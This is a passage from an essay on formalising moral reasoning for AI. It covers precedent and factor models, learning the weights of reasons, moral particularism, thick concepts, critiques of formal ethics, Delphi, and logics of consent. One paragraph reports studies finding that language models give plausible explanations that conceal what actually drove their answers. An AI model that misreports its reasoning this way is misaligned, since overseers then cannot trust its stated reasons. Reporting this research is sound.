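A case in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) shows the difference between the result model and the reason model. It has two factors for the plaintiff, π1 and π3, and two for the defendant, δ1 and δ3. The court decided for the plaintiff on the basis of π1. Suppose a new case has π1, δ1 and δ3. Under the result model, the new court can decide either way, because π3 is missing. Under the reason model, it must decide for the plaintiff, because the first court ranked π1 alone above δ1 and δ3 together. The precedent thus settles which reasons are stronger without using numbers. Thoelke's *Towards a generalized Reason model* (2024) proposes the reason model as a way for AI systems to acquire norms.

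### Thirty readers or one

Dana's case shows what can go wrong with yes-or-no factors. Suppose a panel has already cleared a manager who lost a $900 order because a worker stayed away, and who then showed the worker's private messages to one friend. That case has one factor favoring the manager, OrderLost, and one favoring the worker, MessagesShared.

Dana showed Lee's messages to 30 people. Her case has the same two factors as the precedent, so both of Horty's models require the panel to clear her too. This seems wrong, since forgiving a word to one friend does not commit the panel to forgiving a post to the whole staff. Treating the number of readers as a dimension solves the problem. Thirty readers favor the worker more than one does, so Dana's case is weaker for the manager than the precedent was, and the precedent does not bind the panel.

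Now add a second precedent, in which a manager who had lost the same amount sent the messages to 50 people and the panel found against her. With yes-or-no factors, the two precedents have the same factors and opposite outcomes, so the panel has contradicted itself. With a dimension, they fit together:

| Readers | What the two precedents require |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | clear the manager |
| 2 to 49 | nothing |
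| 50 or more | find against the manager |

Dana falls in the middle row. The dimension has removed a bad constraint, but it hasn't produced a verdict.

The same repair works for broader categories. "Harm" is an intermediate factor, meaning that it rests on more basic facts, which can establish it strongly or weakly. Trevor Bench-Capon showed that some models of precedent give wrong outcomes because they ignore this. In response, *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) argues that the intermediate factors in some of his examples are really dimensions, which a version of the model can already handle.

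Adding dimensions has a drawback, though, because it makes Horty's two models indistinguishable. *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's* (Broughton, 2025) sets out to explain why. On a dimension, whatever weakens one side's case strengthens the other's, so a court can always cite the difference as a new reason that the precedent never ranked. Precedents then bind only cases that are at least as strong in every respect.

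That leaves trade-offs unsettled. If Dana had lost a $5,000 order and shown the messages to two people, the loss would support her case more strongly than in the first precedent, but the number of readers would support it slightly less. Neither precedent would apply, even if most people found the answer obvious. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, argue that a program has to keep the magnitudes to make such trade-offs, and that turning dimensions back into factors loses them.

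### Estimating the weights of reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (AIES 2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit use numerical weights throughout and try to learn them from decided cases. Their system starts from a common philosophical picture in which reasons for and against an act are weighed on a scale. A reason is a tuple (p, c, w, r+) or (p, c, w, r−), where p is a fact, c is an option, w is a default weight of zero or more, and r+ or r− marks whether the fact counts for or against the option. Three other kinds of consideration act on reasons: amplifiers raise a reason's weight, attenuators lower it, and undercutters cancel it.

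The simplest of their four formulas for a reason's final weight is

final weight = u × max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators),

where u is 0 if an undercutter with positive weight applies and 1 otherwise. The program adds up the final weights for each option, subtracting reasons against, and the option with the highest total is permissible. If there is only one such option, it is required.

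In the paper's example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and your own pleasure each count 2 for eating it. Your niece's hunger (3) and pleasure (2) count for giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against. Eating wins by 4 to 2. Two more facts reverse this result, though neither is itself a reason to eat the cake or give it away. The niece regrets the theft, an attenuator of weight 2, so the theft now counts only 1 against giving her the cake. Your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts it and reduces its weight to 0. Giving the cake away now wins by 4 to 2.

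An encoder could treat Lee's promise as a reason for coming in and the colleague's lost shifts as something that modifies that reason. Someone would still have to decide whether the lost shifts attenuate the promise or undercut it, and no weight can correct the wrong choice.

Once the reasons and the connections between them are in place, a genetic algorithm looks for the weights. It works roughly like selective breeding:

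1. Start with ten lists of weights, with every weight at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Score each list by how many training cases it gets right.
3. Keep the better lists, and replace 40 percent of the population with new ones that join the first part of one list to the second part of another.
4. Change one weight at random in each new list.
5. Repeat for 100 generations.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial cases. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, drew 500 cases from it with five options each, and computed the right answers. They then hid the weights, trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. The algorithm got about 90 percent of the test cases right when the network had 50 considerations, and more than 80 percent when it had 100.

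They also checked how much the learning contributed by giving every consideration the same weight of 2.5. The table compares the results for networks of 50 considerations. The other three formulas multiply or divide where the additive one adds and subtracts.

| Formula | Equal weights | Learned weights | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 28.3 |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 23.0 |
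| Mixed 1 | 72.6% | 94.7% | 22.1 |
| Mixed 2 | 72.5% | 94.6% | 22.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 30 to 40 points, which is more than its own figures support. Either way, most of the accuracy comes from knowing which considerations affect which others. The program received this information in advance, and the information was correct because the same network had generated the answers. An encoder working from a forum post could get these relationships wrong.

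When Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the answers in about 40 percent of the training cases with random ones, accuracy stayed above 90 percent. They take this as a sign that the method suits real data. But random errors tend to cancel out. If the people who judge the training cases routinely overlook a manager's power, their errors will all lean the same way, and the algorithm will learn too low a weight for power. A test on cases judged by the same people will not reveal the mistake. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system on real data and that it is not ready for use.

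### Weights in a new setting

A weight learned in one setting may be wrong in another. The experiments with artificial cases can't show whether this happens, because the training and test cases came from one network and so shared its weights. Anderson and colleagues expect legal, business and journalistic ethics each to need its own set of duties. Even the same duty can mean different things in different settings. In MedEthEx, a score of −1 for autonomy means asking a patient to reconsider, but in GenEth's driving cases it means taking control of the car from the driver. Knoks and Slavkovik note a similar problem with agents trained on human feedback, whose moral behavior does not carry over to new environments.

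Suppose a program learns from quarrels between friends that a promise counts 4 and a free weekend counts 2. These weights put Lee in the wrong by 4 to 2. But the friends, unlike Lee, could have said no without losing anything. A defender of weights can reply that a promise has the same default weight everywhere, and that Dana's power over Lee attenuates it, a factor absent from the friends' quarrels. That may well be right, but then the 4 was only the weight of a promise between equals, and no number of further quarrels between equals would have shown this.

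Hooker and Kim's example of the manager framed for the benefit of shareholders is harder to answer this way, because the benefit to enough shareholders would outweigh any fixed weight given to his autonomy.

### Factors that change what other factors count for

Adding up weights assumes that each factor makes the same contribution whatever else is true. But it is wrong not to leave money on the table after dinner in a restaurant, and insulting to leave it at a friend's house.

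| | Leaves money | Leaves nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant | fine | wrong |
| Friend's house | wrong | fine |

Suppose an act is wrong when its score is above zero. The score starts at k, and the program adds r for a restaurant and m for leaving money. The two wrong cases require k + r > 0 and k + m > 0, which add up to 2k + r + m > 0. The two fine cases require k + r + m ≤ 0 and k ≤ 0, which add up to 2k + r + m ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both. Respacing a scale helps with the trouble in MedEthEx, but it won't help here because each factor has only two values. Philosophers who think reasons generally depend on context in this way are called holists.

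Alcaraz and colleagues' system can represent the dinner if the encoder enters the money twice, as a reason for the act and as a reason against it, and lets each setting undercut one of those reasons. This works only for interactions that someone has thought of. Knoks, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Slavkovik have since argued that reasons come in different kinds and should be "something more than mere numbers, which can always be added up".

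The general reply is to make weights conditional, so that a factor's weight depends on the circumstances. One of the tests in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* requires conditional weights, because its target is a model that lets benefits override an ordinary promise at a smaller gap than a formal pledge. With one yes-or-no modifier (formal or not), the promise needs two weights. A second modifier, such as whether the person could safely have refused, makes four. In the worst case, each of the 2^n combinations of n yes-or-no modifiers needs its own weight, so ten modifiers require 1,024 weights for a single factor. If each of the ten has five levels, like the Andersons' scale from −2 to +2, the count is 5^10, or nearly ten million.

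The 2024 system avoids this by giving each modifier one weight and combining them with a formula, so ten modifiers need only 11 numbers. This works only if modifiers combine the way the formula assumes. Suppose that neither a threat nor a need for money does much to weaken Lee's promise, but that the two together cancel it. A formula that subtracts two small attenuators would wrongly leave most of the promise's weight in place. The encoder can add a separate consideration for the pair, but only after noticing that the pair matters. Learning all 1,024 weights from cases would avoid the assumption, but 200 training cases would leave at least 824 combinations without an example.

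Law has the same difficulty on a larger scale. CATO's 26 factors allow 2^26 possible case descriptions, or about 67 million, so a lawyer can nearly always find some difference from a precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) reduces this number by grouping factors under the legal issues they bear on. Each issue has at most five factors or sub-issues directly under it, so it needs at most 2^5 = 32 cases, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree of issues.

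This is probably the best answer to the problem of numbers, but it assumes that factors under different issues do not affect each other. Trade secrets law supplies the issues, but the designer of a program for everyday quarrels has to choose them. If the designer puts Dana's control of the rota under consent and her 30 readers under proportionality, her power can make Lee's yes count for less, but it can't make the posting any worse. Listing her power under both issues would fix that but would double the number of cases that proportionality needs.

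## The view that moral judgement should not be codified

Every repair so far has depended on somebody noticing a fact that mattered, such as what happened to Lee's colleague. Some philosophers think the repairs will never be finished, because good moral judgement goes beyond any set of rules. Other critics worry less about the rules' accuracy and object that whoever chooses the symbols gains power over everyone the verdicts affect.

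### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which holds, against generalism, that sound moral thinking does not depend on principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he bases his case on holism. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it, as with the money left on the dinner table.

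Dancy thinks that reasons for belief already work this way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The red appearance no longer counts in favor of red at all, rather than being outweighed. Reasons for action work similarly. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but for someone protesting against a bad law it may count in favor. Wiping a man's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is a torturer at work.

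W. D. Ross thought that a promise always gives at least some reason to keep it. Dancy asks what follows from a promise not to keep one's next three promises. A generalist can add conditions to the principle, such as that the promised act is not immoral and that nobody extracted the promise by threats. Dancy sees no obvious point at which to stop adding them. He also thinks that the amended principle no longer states a reason. If Lee promised to come in on Saturday, the absence of threats is an enabling condition. It has to hold for the promise to give Lee a reason to come in, but it is not itself a reason to come in.

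The complaint about enabling conditions is not a serious problem for a programmer, because a program does not have to identify which item on a list is the real reason, as long as the list produces the right verdicts. An endless list could not be programmed, but holism does not show that the list is endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes the usual reply, that reasons can vary with context in a way that rules fully capture. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favor of an act only when the act is consistent with his supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative. On this view, a single principle determines in which cases happiness counts.

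Default logic, a kind of nonmonotonic logic, handles Dancy's drug in three lines:

1. If it looks red, conclude that it is red.
2. If you have taken the drug, ignore rule 1.
3. If you have taken the drug and it looks red, conclude that it is blue.

John Horty, who also gave the two accounts of precedent, treats reasons in general as defaults like these. Dancy counters that if reasons are free to vary, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". But whether the fit is accidental depends on why the reasons vary, and in the drug example the explanation is obvious. Perhaps only some features change what they count for. Garrett Cullity defends this weak particularism in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002).

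Even with defaults, the search for exceptions has to stop somewhere. Richard Holton suggests that a moral principle contains a hidden clause, "and that's it". For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. The clause means that no other principle takes over, given the facts. A program that uses defaults makes a similar assumption whenever it treats an unrecorded defeater as absent. If the encoder leaves out the colleague, the program in effect treats Lee's promise as the only relevant fact.

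### What a kind person notices

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the classic argument for expecting the list to go on forever. Kind people pay attention to others' feelings but don't always spare those feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right to something, even though respecting that right will upset a friend, and a reliably kind person can tell when this is so. McDowell concludes that kindness and fairness are parts of a single ability to see what a situation requires. If he is right, designers can't keep the number of cases manageable by treating feelings and rights as separate issues.

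McDowell also doubts that a good person always weighs reasons. In his view, when courage requires someone to stay, the danger is "silenced", which means that it gives no reason at all to leave in that situation. A system that only adds up weights would instead treat the danger as a strong reason to leave that is outweighed.

McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what the good person knows. He thinks that however careful the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. He offers little proof of this and expects an unprejudiced reader to find it plausible. He spends most of his effort on the prejudice that consistent, rational behavior must follow a rule that somebody could state.

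McDowell's main argument uses an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way, and everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his understanding of the rule as well as ours. Restating the rule might not help, because he would have to apply the restatement too. According to McDowell, most people continue the series in the same way because they share a human sense of what is similar to what. He argues that if even arithmetic depends on this sense, moral judgement can depend on it and still be rational.

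This argument answers an objection to the view that moral judgement can't be codified, but it doesn't show that the view is true. The rule "add 2" is easy to program, whatever following it ultimately rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if arguments of this kind worked, they would establish particularism wherever people apply concepts, so they would show nothing distinctive about morality.

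A less famous part of the paper is more of a problem for formal systems. Someone skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The short explanation is that he cares about his friends and this one needed him. But he could have dwelt on many other facts that evening, and good judgement consisted in seeing that his friend's trouble was the one that mattered. In a formal moral reasoning system, the person encoding the case does this part of the judging when choosing which facts to write down.

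### Words that judge and words with fuzzy edges

The encoder can also bring in a judgement by choosing a word such as "exploitative", which both describes and evaluates an act. Philosophers call such concepts thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016) gives kind, selfish and cruel as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as right and bad, which evaluate an act without saying much about it.

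Suppose a designer adds the predicate Exploits(x, y). An encoder who sets Exploits(Dana, Lee) to true has already done most of the judging. The designer could instead define the predicate in neutral terms, so that x exploits y if x controls y's working hours and y works for x unpaid. But that definition would also cover a daughter who happily helps in her father's shop on Saturdays. An exception for families would excuse a father who keeps his daughter out of school to work in the shop.

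Many philosophers think such definitions will always fail because thick concepts are shapeless, meaning that the acts each concept applies to share no feature that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks a thick concept's evaluation cannot be separated from its description must accept shapelessness, and with it holism and particularism. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, replies that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why thick concepts appear shapeless. The weaker claim that the meaning of "exploitative" contains no neutral pattern would still allow exploitative acts to share one. A designer needs only that pattern, which somebody could discover by studying the acts.

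H. L. A. Hart found a related difficulty in ordinary descriptive words. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. General words have a core of settled cases and an uncertain edge, a feature Hart called open texture. Lawmakers cannot settle the edge in advance because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they would want in the cases they don't foresee. When a toy car appears in the park, someone has to choose between children's enjoyment and other visitors' peace.

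Dana's workplace might adopt a rule against sharing a colleague's private messages. The rule would clearly cover what she did, but it is less clear whether it would cover showing the messages to a lawyer or pasting them into a chatbot for advice on how to answer. Hart did not think this made rules useless, since most cases fall in the core. A program could follow him by applying the rule to core cases and sending the rest to a person, but it would first need some way to tell the two apart.

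### Whether a concept that people can learn needs a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there is something to codify. They begin with how facts change people's moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and think it was wrong after all. At each step, our verdict depends on a description of what happened.

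Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument and replies to it. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People learn a concept such as "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the acts it applies to have something in common, which people have picked up.
4. So wrong acts share a pattern that one could in principle describe without moral terms.

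The pattern that wrong acts share may be messy. Wittgenstein thought that games have no one feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games could still share the property of having F1 or F2 or F3, where each F is one of those similarities. They add that people apply moral words to acts because of what the acts are like. For example, critics ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and expect them to point to a difference between the two. If wrong acts had no pattern, using one word for all of them would seem arbitrary.

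Tsu gives several replies. One, from Jay Garfield, is that people can learn a pattern only if it is fairly short and clear, yet hardly anyone has produced a convincing one even for "game". Another draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical examples rather than features common to all. For example, people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. Horty's defaults offer a third explanation, in which people learn that birds fly and also learn what cancels that default.

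Tsu's last reply, which is also McDowell's, is that learners come to share a point of view. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colorful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not see why they are pious.

Defaults fit poorly with particularism, because a complete set of defaults and defeaters would itself be a code. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that a learner with a finite brain must rely on some pattern, but the learner need not be able to state it. A trained neural network, for example, uses a long list of numbers to apply a word to new cases, although nobody wrote the rule and nobody can simply read it off the numbers. Moral concepts could likewise follow a real pattern that is far too complicated to state with four predicates, or even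 forty. A formal moral reasoning system needs a version of the pattern short enough for people to write and check.

### Who chooses the vocabulary

Even if a designer found such a version, Herzog would still urge caution because of how formal ethics affects the people who have to live with it (*On formal ethics versus inclusive moral deliberation*, *AI and Ethics*, 2021).

Herzog starts from Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, on which people should settle moral norms through a discussion that only the better argument can win. Everyone affected must be able to take part, contribute equally and empathise with the others. Participants must be open with each other, and differences in power should not decide the outcome. Herzog accepts Michel Foucault's point that power is always present, so he treats Habermas's conditions as an ideal to move towards. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

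1. Moral progress requires many people to understand why something is right or wrong, as well as knowing that it is.
2. People gain this understanding by deliberating, alone and with each other.
3. Formal notation shuts out people who cannot read it, and group membership and expertise add a social barrier.
4. Supporters of formal ethics often treat emotion as a source of error, which leaves less room for empathy.
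5. The companies that build the machines also choose how they handle moral questions, so economic power becomes power over moral norms.
6. Formal ethics therefore tends to get in the way of moral progress.

Herzog's main example is driverless cars. Tesla announced that all its cars from 2016 would have the hardware for autonomous driving, probably before any national agency had published preliminary ethical guidelines. The company kept the details of its software secret and could update more than a million cars almost at once. Such cars might reduce deaths overall while putting some road users, such as cyclists, at more risk. He thinks society should deliberate about this trade-off instead of leaving it to whatever the technology currently allows.

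Herzog also discusses the artificial moral adviser proposed by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, a program that would collect the relevant facts and recommend an act that fits the user's own moral standards. This avoids imposing one moral theory on everybody. But Herzog doubts that people who follow its advice will come to understand the reasons, just as people don't improve their sense of direction by reading magazines in a self-driving car. The supplier would also influence which data the adviser collects, and biases too small to notice in one recommendation could add up over many users.

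The adviser is a better example than Tesla, whose secrecy and market position would be just as worrying if its software contained no formal ethics. Herzog says that formal ethics does not create these imbalances, though it may be complicit in them. The adviser does raise a problem with automated moral advice itself, but the size of the problem depends on how people use the advice, since someone who argues with a recommendation is still deliberating. Herzog allows for this in his conclusion, where he accepts tools that train people in ethical reflection or help them debate. He also accepts formal systems that carry out a consensus people have reached openly and can reopen.

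A defender of formal methods can reply that a written rule is easier to contest than a hidden judgement. Anyone can read the table that Munir and colleagues published and point out its faults. If a panel simply felt that Lee was in the wrong, he would have no stated reasoning to challenge. The philosopher Stephen Darwall similarly argues that people can hold each other accountable only through principles they can state publicly. Particularists answer that people can do so by citing the reasons in the case at hand.

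Rules may also limit special pleading, in which people make exceptions for themselves without realising it. If, before she lost the order, Dana had accepted a rule against sharing private messages, she might have found it harder to decide that her own case was different. Dancy's advice is to look harder at the case, but that seems to expect too much of someone who has just lost $900.

A missing category is harder to contest than a wrong entry. Lee can argue that harm should be 0, but the form has no place for "I was afraid of losing my shifts". To add one, he would have to persuade the designer to change the system for everyone. He also needs access to the rule, in language he can follow. Herzog likewise says that the results of formal ethics have to go back into ordinary language.

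### Leaving the verdict to people

The simplest alternative is not to automate the verdict. Levine, in *consequences of particularism*, points out that a particularist must reject any computational method for settling moral questions, but that particularism is consistent with public deliberation. So the two lines of criticism lead to the same conclusion. People who judge Lee can ask him why he stayed away, and they can take his answer into account even if nobody anticipated it.

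But people may judge badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields suggests that rules do better. It is hard to know how far this applies to moral judgement. If a psychologist and a formula both predict whether a patient will relapse, we can check their predictions against what happens, but no later event will show whether Lee was wrong to stay away.

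Rules are also useful even if they are no more accurate than judging case by case, because they make people's behavior easier to predict. Brad Hooker argues that people need this predictability in order to cooperate. If Lee knows in advance what his workplace will excuse, he can plan accordingly. Dancy thinks people who judge case by case can be predictable enough, but this is probably truer among friends than in a company with 30 staff.

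### Learning verdicts from examples

The other option is to automate the verdict without listing any factors. In McDowell's account, pupils learn a moral concept from a few examples and some discussion of them, and a machine might learn one in a similar way from a great many examples. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for building moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate.

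The best-known early attempt was Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user typed a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a judgement such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude". The researchers had trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, without giving it predicates for harm or intent. Most of the judgements came from American crowdworkers, and some of the situations came from r/AmItheAsshole. People who checked Delphi's answers agreed with about 92 percent of them.

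Delphi handled some of the variation that particularists care about. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. But users also got it to rate genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. It had apparently learned that making people happy tends to improve a verdict, but not the cases in which it shouldn't. Dancy warns against this kind of mistake, and Delphi made it without any written principles.

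Herzog's objection also applies to Delphi. The year before Delphi's release, *What's wrong with formalising ethics for AI?* (2020), an IDEA Centre podcast episode with Herzog, asked whether anything was wrong with an AI that trawls the internet and aggregates the moral opinions it finds. Delphi's crowdworkers judged situations separately, without having to persuade each other, and the people in the situations had no say.

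In a fuller account published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Delphi's developers described it as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and reported that it had biases and little cultural awareness. They also tested a hybrid that combined the learned model with explicit moral rules, which they had originally left out. Meanwhile, general-purpose language models made a specialised system like Delphi less necessary, because they can read a whole forum post, give a verdict, explain it and answer objections.

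A model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

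Changing the case is a better test. Suppose a model blames Lee for staying away, but stops blaming him once the description mentions that a colleague refused and lost shifts. The added sentence made a difference, at least in this description, but one comparison is not enough because wording that should not matter can also change a language model's verdict. To check whether the model recognised a threat, a tester could change the description so that the colleague lost shifts because the business closed for repairs. If the model still excuses Lee, the threat was probably not what changed the verdict.

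Tests like this can show whether a verdict depends on a fact only if someone thinks to vary that fact. They do not show whether the model will treat the same fact the same way in a very different case. A formal moral reasoning system is easier to inspect, but its verdicts can be traced back only as far as its entries. If GPT-5.1 records harm = 0 for Lee, anyone who wants to know why it did not record 1 has to examine a learned model.

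## Is consent a fact, an act or the absence of defects?

Munir and colleagues' form has no entry for consent. The easiest repair would be to add a fifth predicate, Consented(Lee), but encoders would struggle to fill it in. One might write 1 because Lee said yes to Dana, another 0 because Lee never wanted to give up his Saturday, and a third 0 because a yes given under threat doesn't count. All three could agree about what happened but disagree about whether "consented" means that Lee said yes, that he was willing, or that his agreement was binding.

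Lee's yes also had two effects. It gave Dana permission to use a Saturday she otherwise had no right to, and it gave Lee a duty to come in. Philosophers usually keep the word "consent" for giving the permission and call taking on the duty a promise or an agreement. Both are exercises of a normative power, the ability to change someone's rights or duties by an act such as consenting or promising. Heidi Hurd, in *The moral magic of consent* (1996), compares this power to magic because people create and remove each other's rights and obligations just by deciding to.

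### What it takes to consent

Hurd and Larry Alexander both think that consent is a state of mind, but they disagree about which one. Hurd thinks the consenter intends the other person to do the act, while Alexander thinks she mentally waives her claim that he not do it. On either view, the permission exists before she tells him, though telling him is useful because he needs to know that he has it.

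The main rival is a hybrid view, on which the consenter must have the state of mind and also communicate it. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) explains that some versions require the other person to understand the message, while others, such as Victor Tadros's, require only an attempt to send it. A smaller group of philosophers thinks communication is enough, whatever the consenter's state of mind.

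Renzo tests these views on the case of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father doesn't want his son to become a thief but has no way to reach him, so he silently decides that his son may have the money. On the mental view, the son has permission to take the money, while on the other views he steals it.

| What happens | State of mind | Hybrid | Communication alone |
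| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The father silently decides that his son may take the money | consent | no consent | no consent |
| Someone decides to lend a bike and says so in an email that goes to spam | consent | consent, if trying is enough | no consent |
| Someone clicks "I agree" by mistake | no consent | no consent | consent |
| Someone means yes, says yes and is understood | consent | consent | consent |

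Renzo admits that people's intuitions about the father will differ, so he argues from the purpose of consent, which is to give people control over whether others wrong them. A father who can waive his claim silently has more of this control than one who can't. Renzo also imagines that everyone has a device that lights up when they waive a claim. He sees no reason to wait for a car's owner to speak once the owner's device has lit up. Words would then matter only as evidence of the owner's decision.

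Healey (2022) argues in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that control is only part of what makes consent valuable. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can put up a barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her wishes. She controls what happens to her, and we can suppose she also controls whether he would be wronging her. Something is still badly wrong with the marriage, because her husband doesn't treat her decision as a limit on what he may do. Healey concludes that a shared understanding about consent is valuable in itself, and that this supports requiring acts of consent to be public. His argument is mainly about close relationships, so it is less persuasive for a manager and her staff.

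Whichever view is right, an encoder reading a forum post has only the words and may infer the person's state of mind from what people usually want. Renzo discusses an example of Mollie Gerver's in which Katya's neighbor is abroad and a hurricane threatens his porch. Katya infers that he would want her to enter his property and prop it up. She may well be right to do so, but Renzo denies that this is full consent, because she would draw the same inference if her neighbor had decided, on a whim, to refuse. Likewise, an encoder who writes Consented = 1 because most people would have agreed is recording a prediction rather than the person's consent.

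### What consent changes

On a common view, valid consent cancels a duty that someone owes to the consenter. Dana owes Lee a duty not to show his private messages to other people. If he agrees, she no longer wrongs him by showing them. She may still do wrong, for example if the messages contain a colleague's secret. Renzo makes the same point about someone who borrows a friend's car, with permission, when the friend's family needs it. So a program that finds valid consent has to remove that one duty and check the others before it concludes that someone did nothing wrong.

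The legal philosopher Dempsey argues instead that valid consent creates an exclusionary permission, which allows the other person to disregard certain reasons, here those based on the consenter's well-being. Dempsey thinks this permission transforms the act only if the other person acts on it, so consent does not transform an act done without any regard to it or for sadistic reasons.

Suppose Lee lets Dana show the staff one of his clumsier messages as an example of how not to write to customers, but Dana had already decided to show it whatever he said. If consent simply cancels her duty not to show it, she doesn't wrong him. On Dempsey's account she does, and she also wrongs him if she shows it because she enjoys his embarrassment. A program based on the first account only has to delete a duty, while one based on Dempsey's needs a record of Dana's reasons.

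Dempsey's account seems right that motives matter, but it has trouble explaining harmless wrongs. If Dana secretly reads Lee's messages, finds nothing but a shopping list and never mentions it, Lee's well-being may not suffer, but she still needed his consent. The cancelling account explains this easily, because she owed him a duty not to look.

### Consent as an update

Consent changes which duties hold, so a program can represent it as an update, an operation that takes one set of duties and returns another. *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (Dong and Roy, 2021) develops this approach for legal powers. It starts from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's 1913 distinction between relations such as claims and duties and the power to change them. Some logicians before Dong and Roy had defined a power as a permission to bring about a new duty, which does not distinguish what people can do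 from what they may do.

Dong and Roy's model has two parts. One is a set of possible situations, ranked by how well they fit what one person owes another. Roughly, i owes it to j that something be so if it is so in all the best situations on that ranking. The other part is a set of actions. Each action has a precondition and may change some facts, and the actions have a ranking of their own. Performing an action a in a situation w gives a new situation (w, a). The new ranking follows the actions first and uses the old ranking to break ties:

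(w, a) ≤ (w′, a′) if a ranks below a′, or if a and a′ rank equally and w ≤ w′.

Dong and Roy say that someone has a power over a duty if one of their available actions would change whether the duty holds. If nothing a person can do would change it, others have an immunity against that person. Dong and Roy's initial definition required only that the duty hold after the action, which was too broad because it gave people power over every duty that they left alone.

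The main example comes from German contract law. A homeowner hires an agent to buy supplies and tells him to spend no more than €500. The agent buys €600 worth from a shop.

1. Before the sale, the homeowner owes the shop nothing, and the agent owes her a duty not to put her €600 in debt.
2. The agent buys the goods in her name.
3. After the sale, the goods are hers and she owes the shop €600.

The sale is valid because German law protects the shop, unless the shop colluded with the agent or should have known about the limit. But the agent was not allowed to make the purchase. To capture this, Dong and Roy add a symbol V for a violation and count an action as permissible only if V is false afterwards. They then stipulate that V is true after the purchase. The model contains no prices, so the designer has to compare 600 with 500 and notice the breach.

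The same distinction applies to Dana. She may be able to give Lee a duty to work on Saturday by asking him and getting his agreement, even if company policy forbids her to ask for unpaid work. One entry would record the duty, and another would record that she broke a rule in creating it.

Updates can also be reversed. In another of Dong and Roy's examples, a parking officer issues a ticket to a driver who parked without a permit, and the ticket creates a duty to pay a fine. The officer's superior then cancels the ticket, which returns the model to its original state. A related approach, which represents such acts as public announcements, cannot reverse them because it deletes situations permanently.

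Dong and Roy acknowledge that the parking example has an awkward result. After the officer issues the ticket, the model implies that Ivy ought to park without a permit, because no other situation now ranks at least as high as the actual one, and so whatever is true in the actual one counts as obligatory. The fault lies in the underlying theory of obligation, which they say a designer could replace. Even so, the example shows that a logic can handle a change in duties correctly while getting some of the duties wrong.

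### Scope, expiry and withdrawal

Permission covers particular acts, people and times. If Lee lets Dana show message 4 to HR before Friday, Dana may not post all the messages to 30 staff, or show HR message 4 a month later. The predicate Consented(Lee) omits these limits. Someone encoding the permission would need something like May(Dana, show(message 4, HR), before Friday), and would still have to decide whether HR includes the outside lawyer who advises it.

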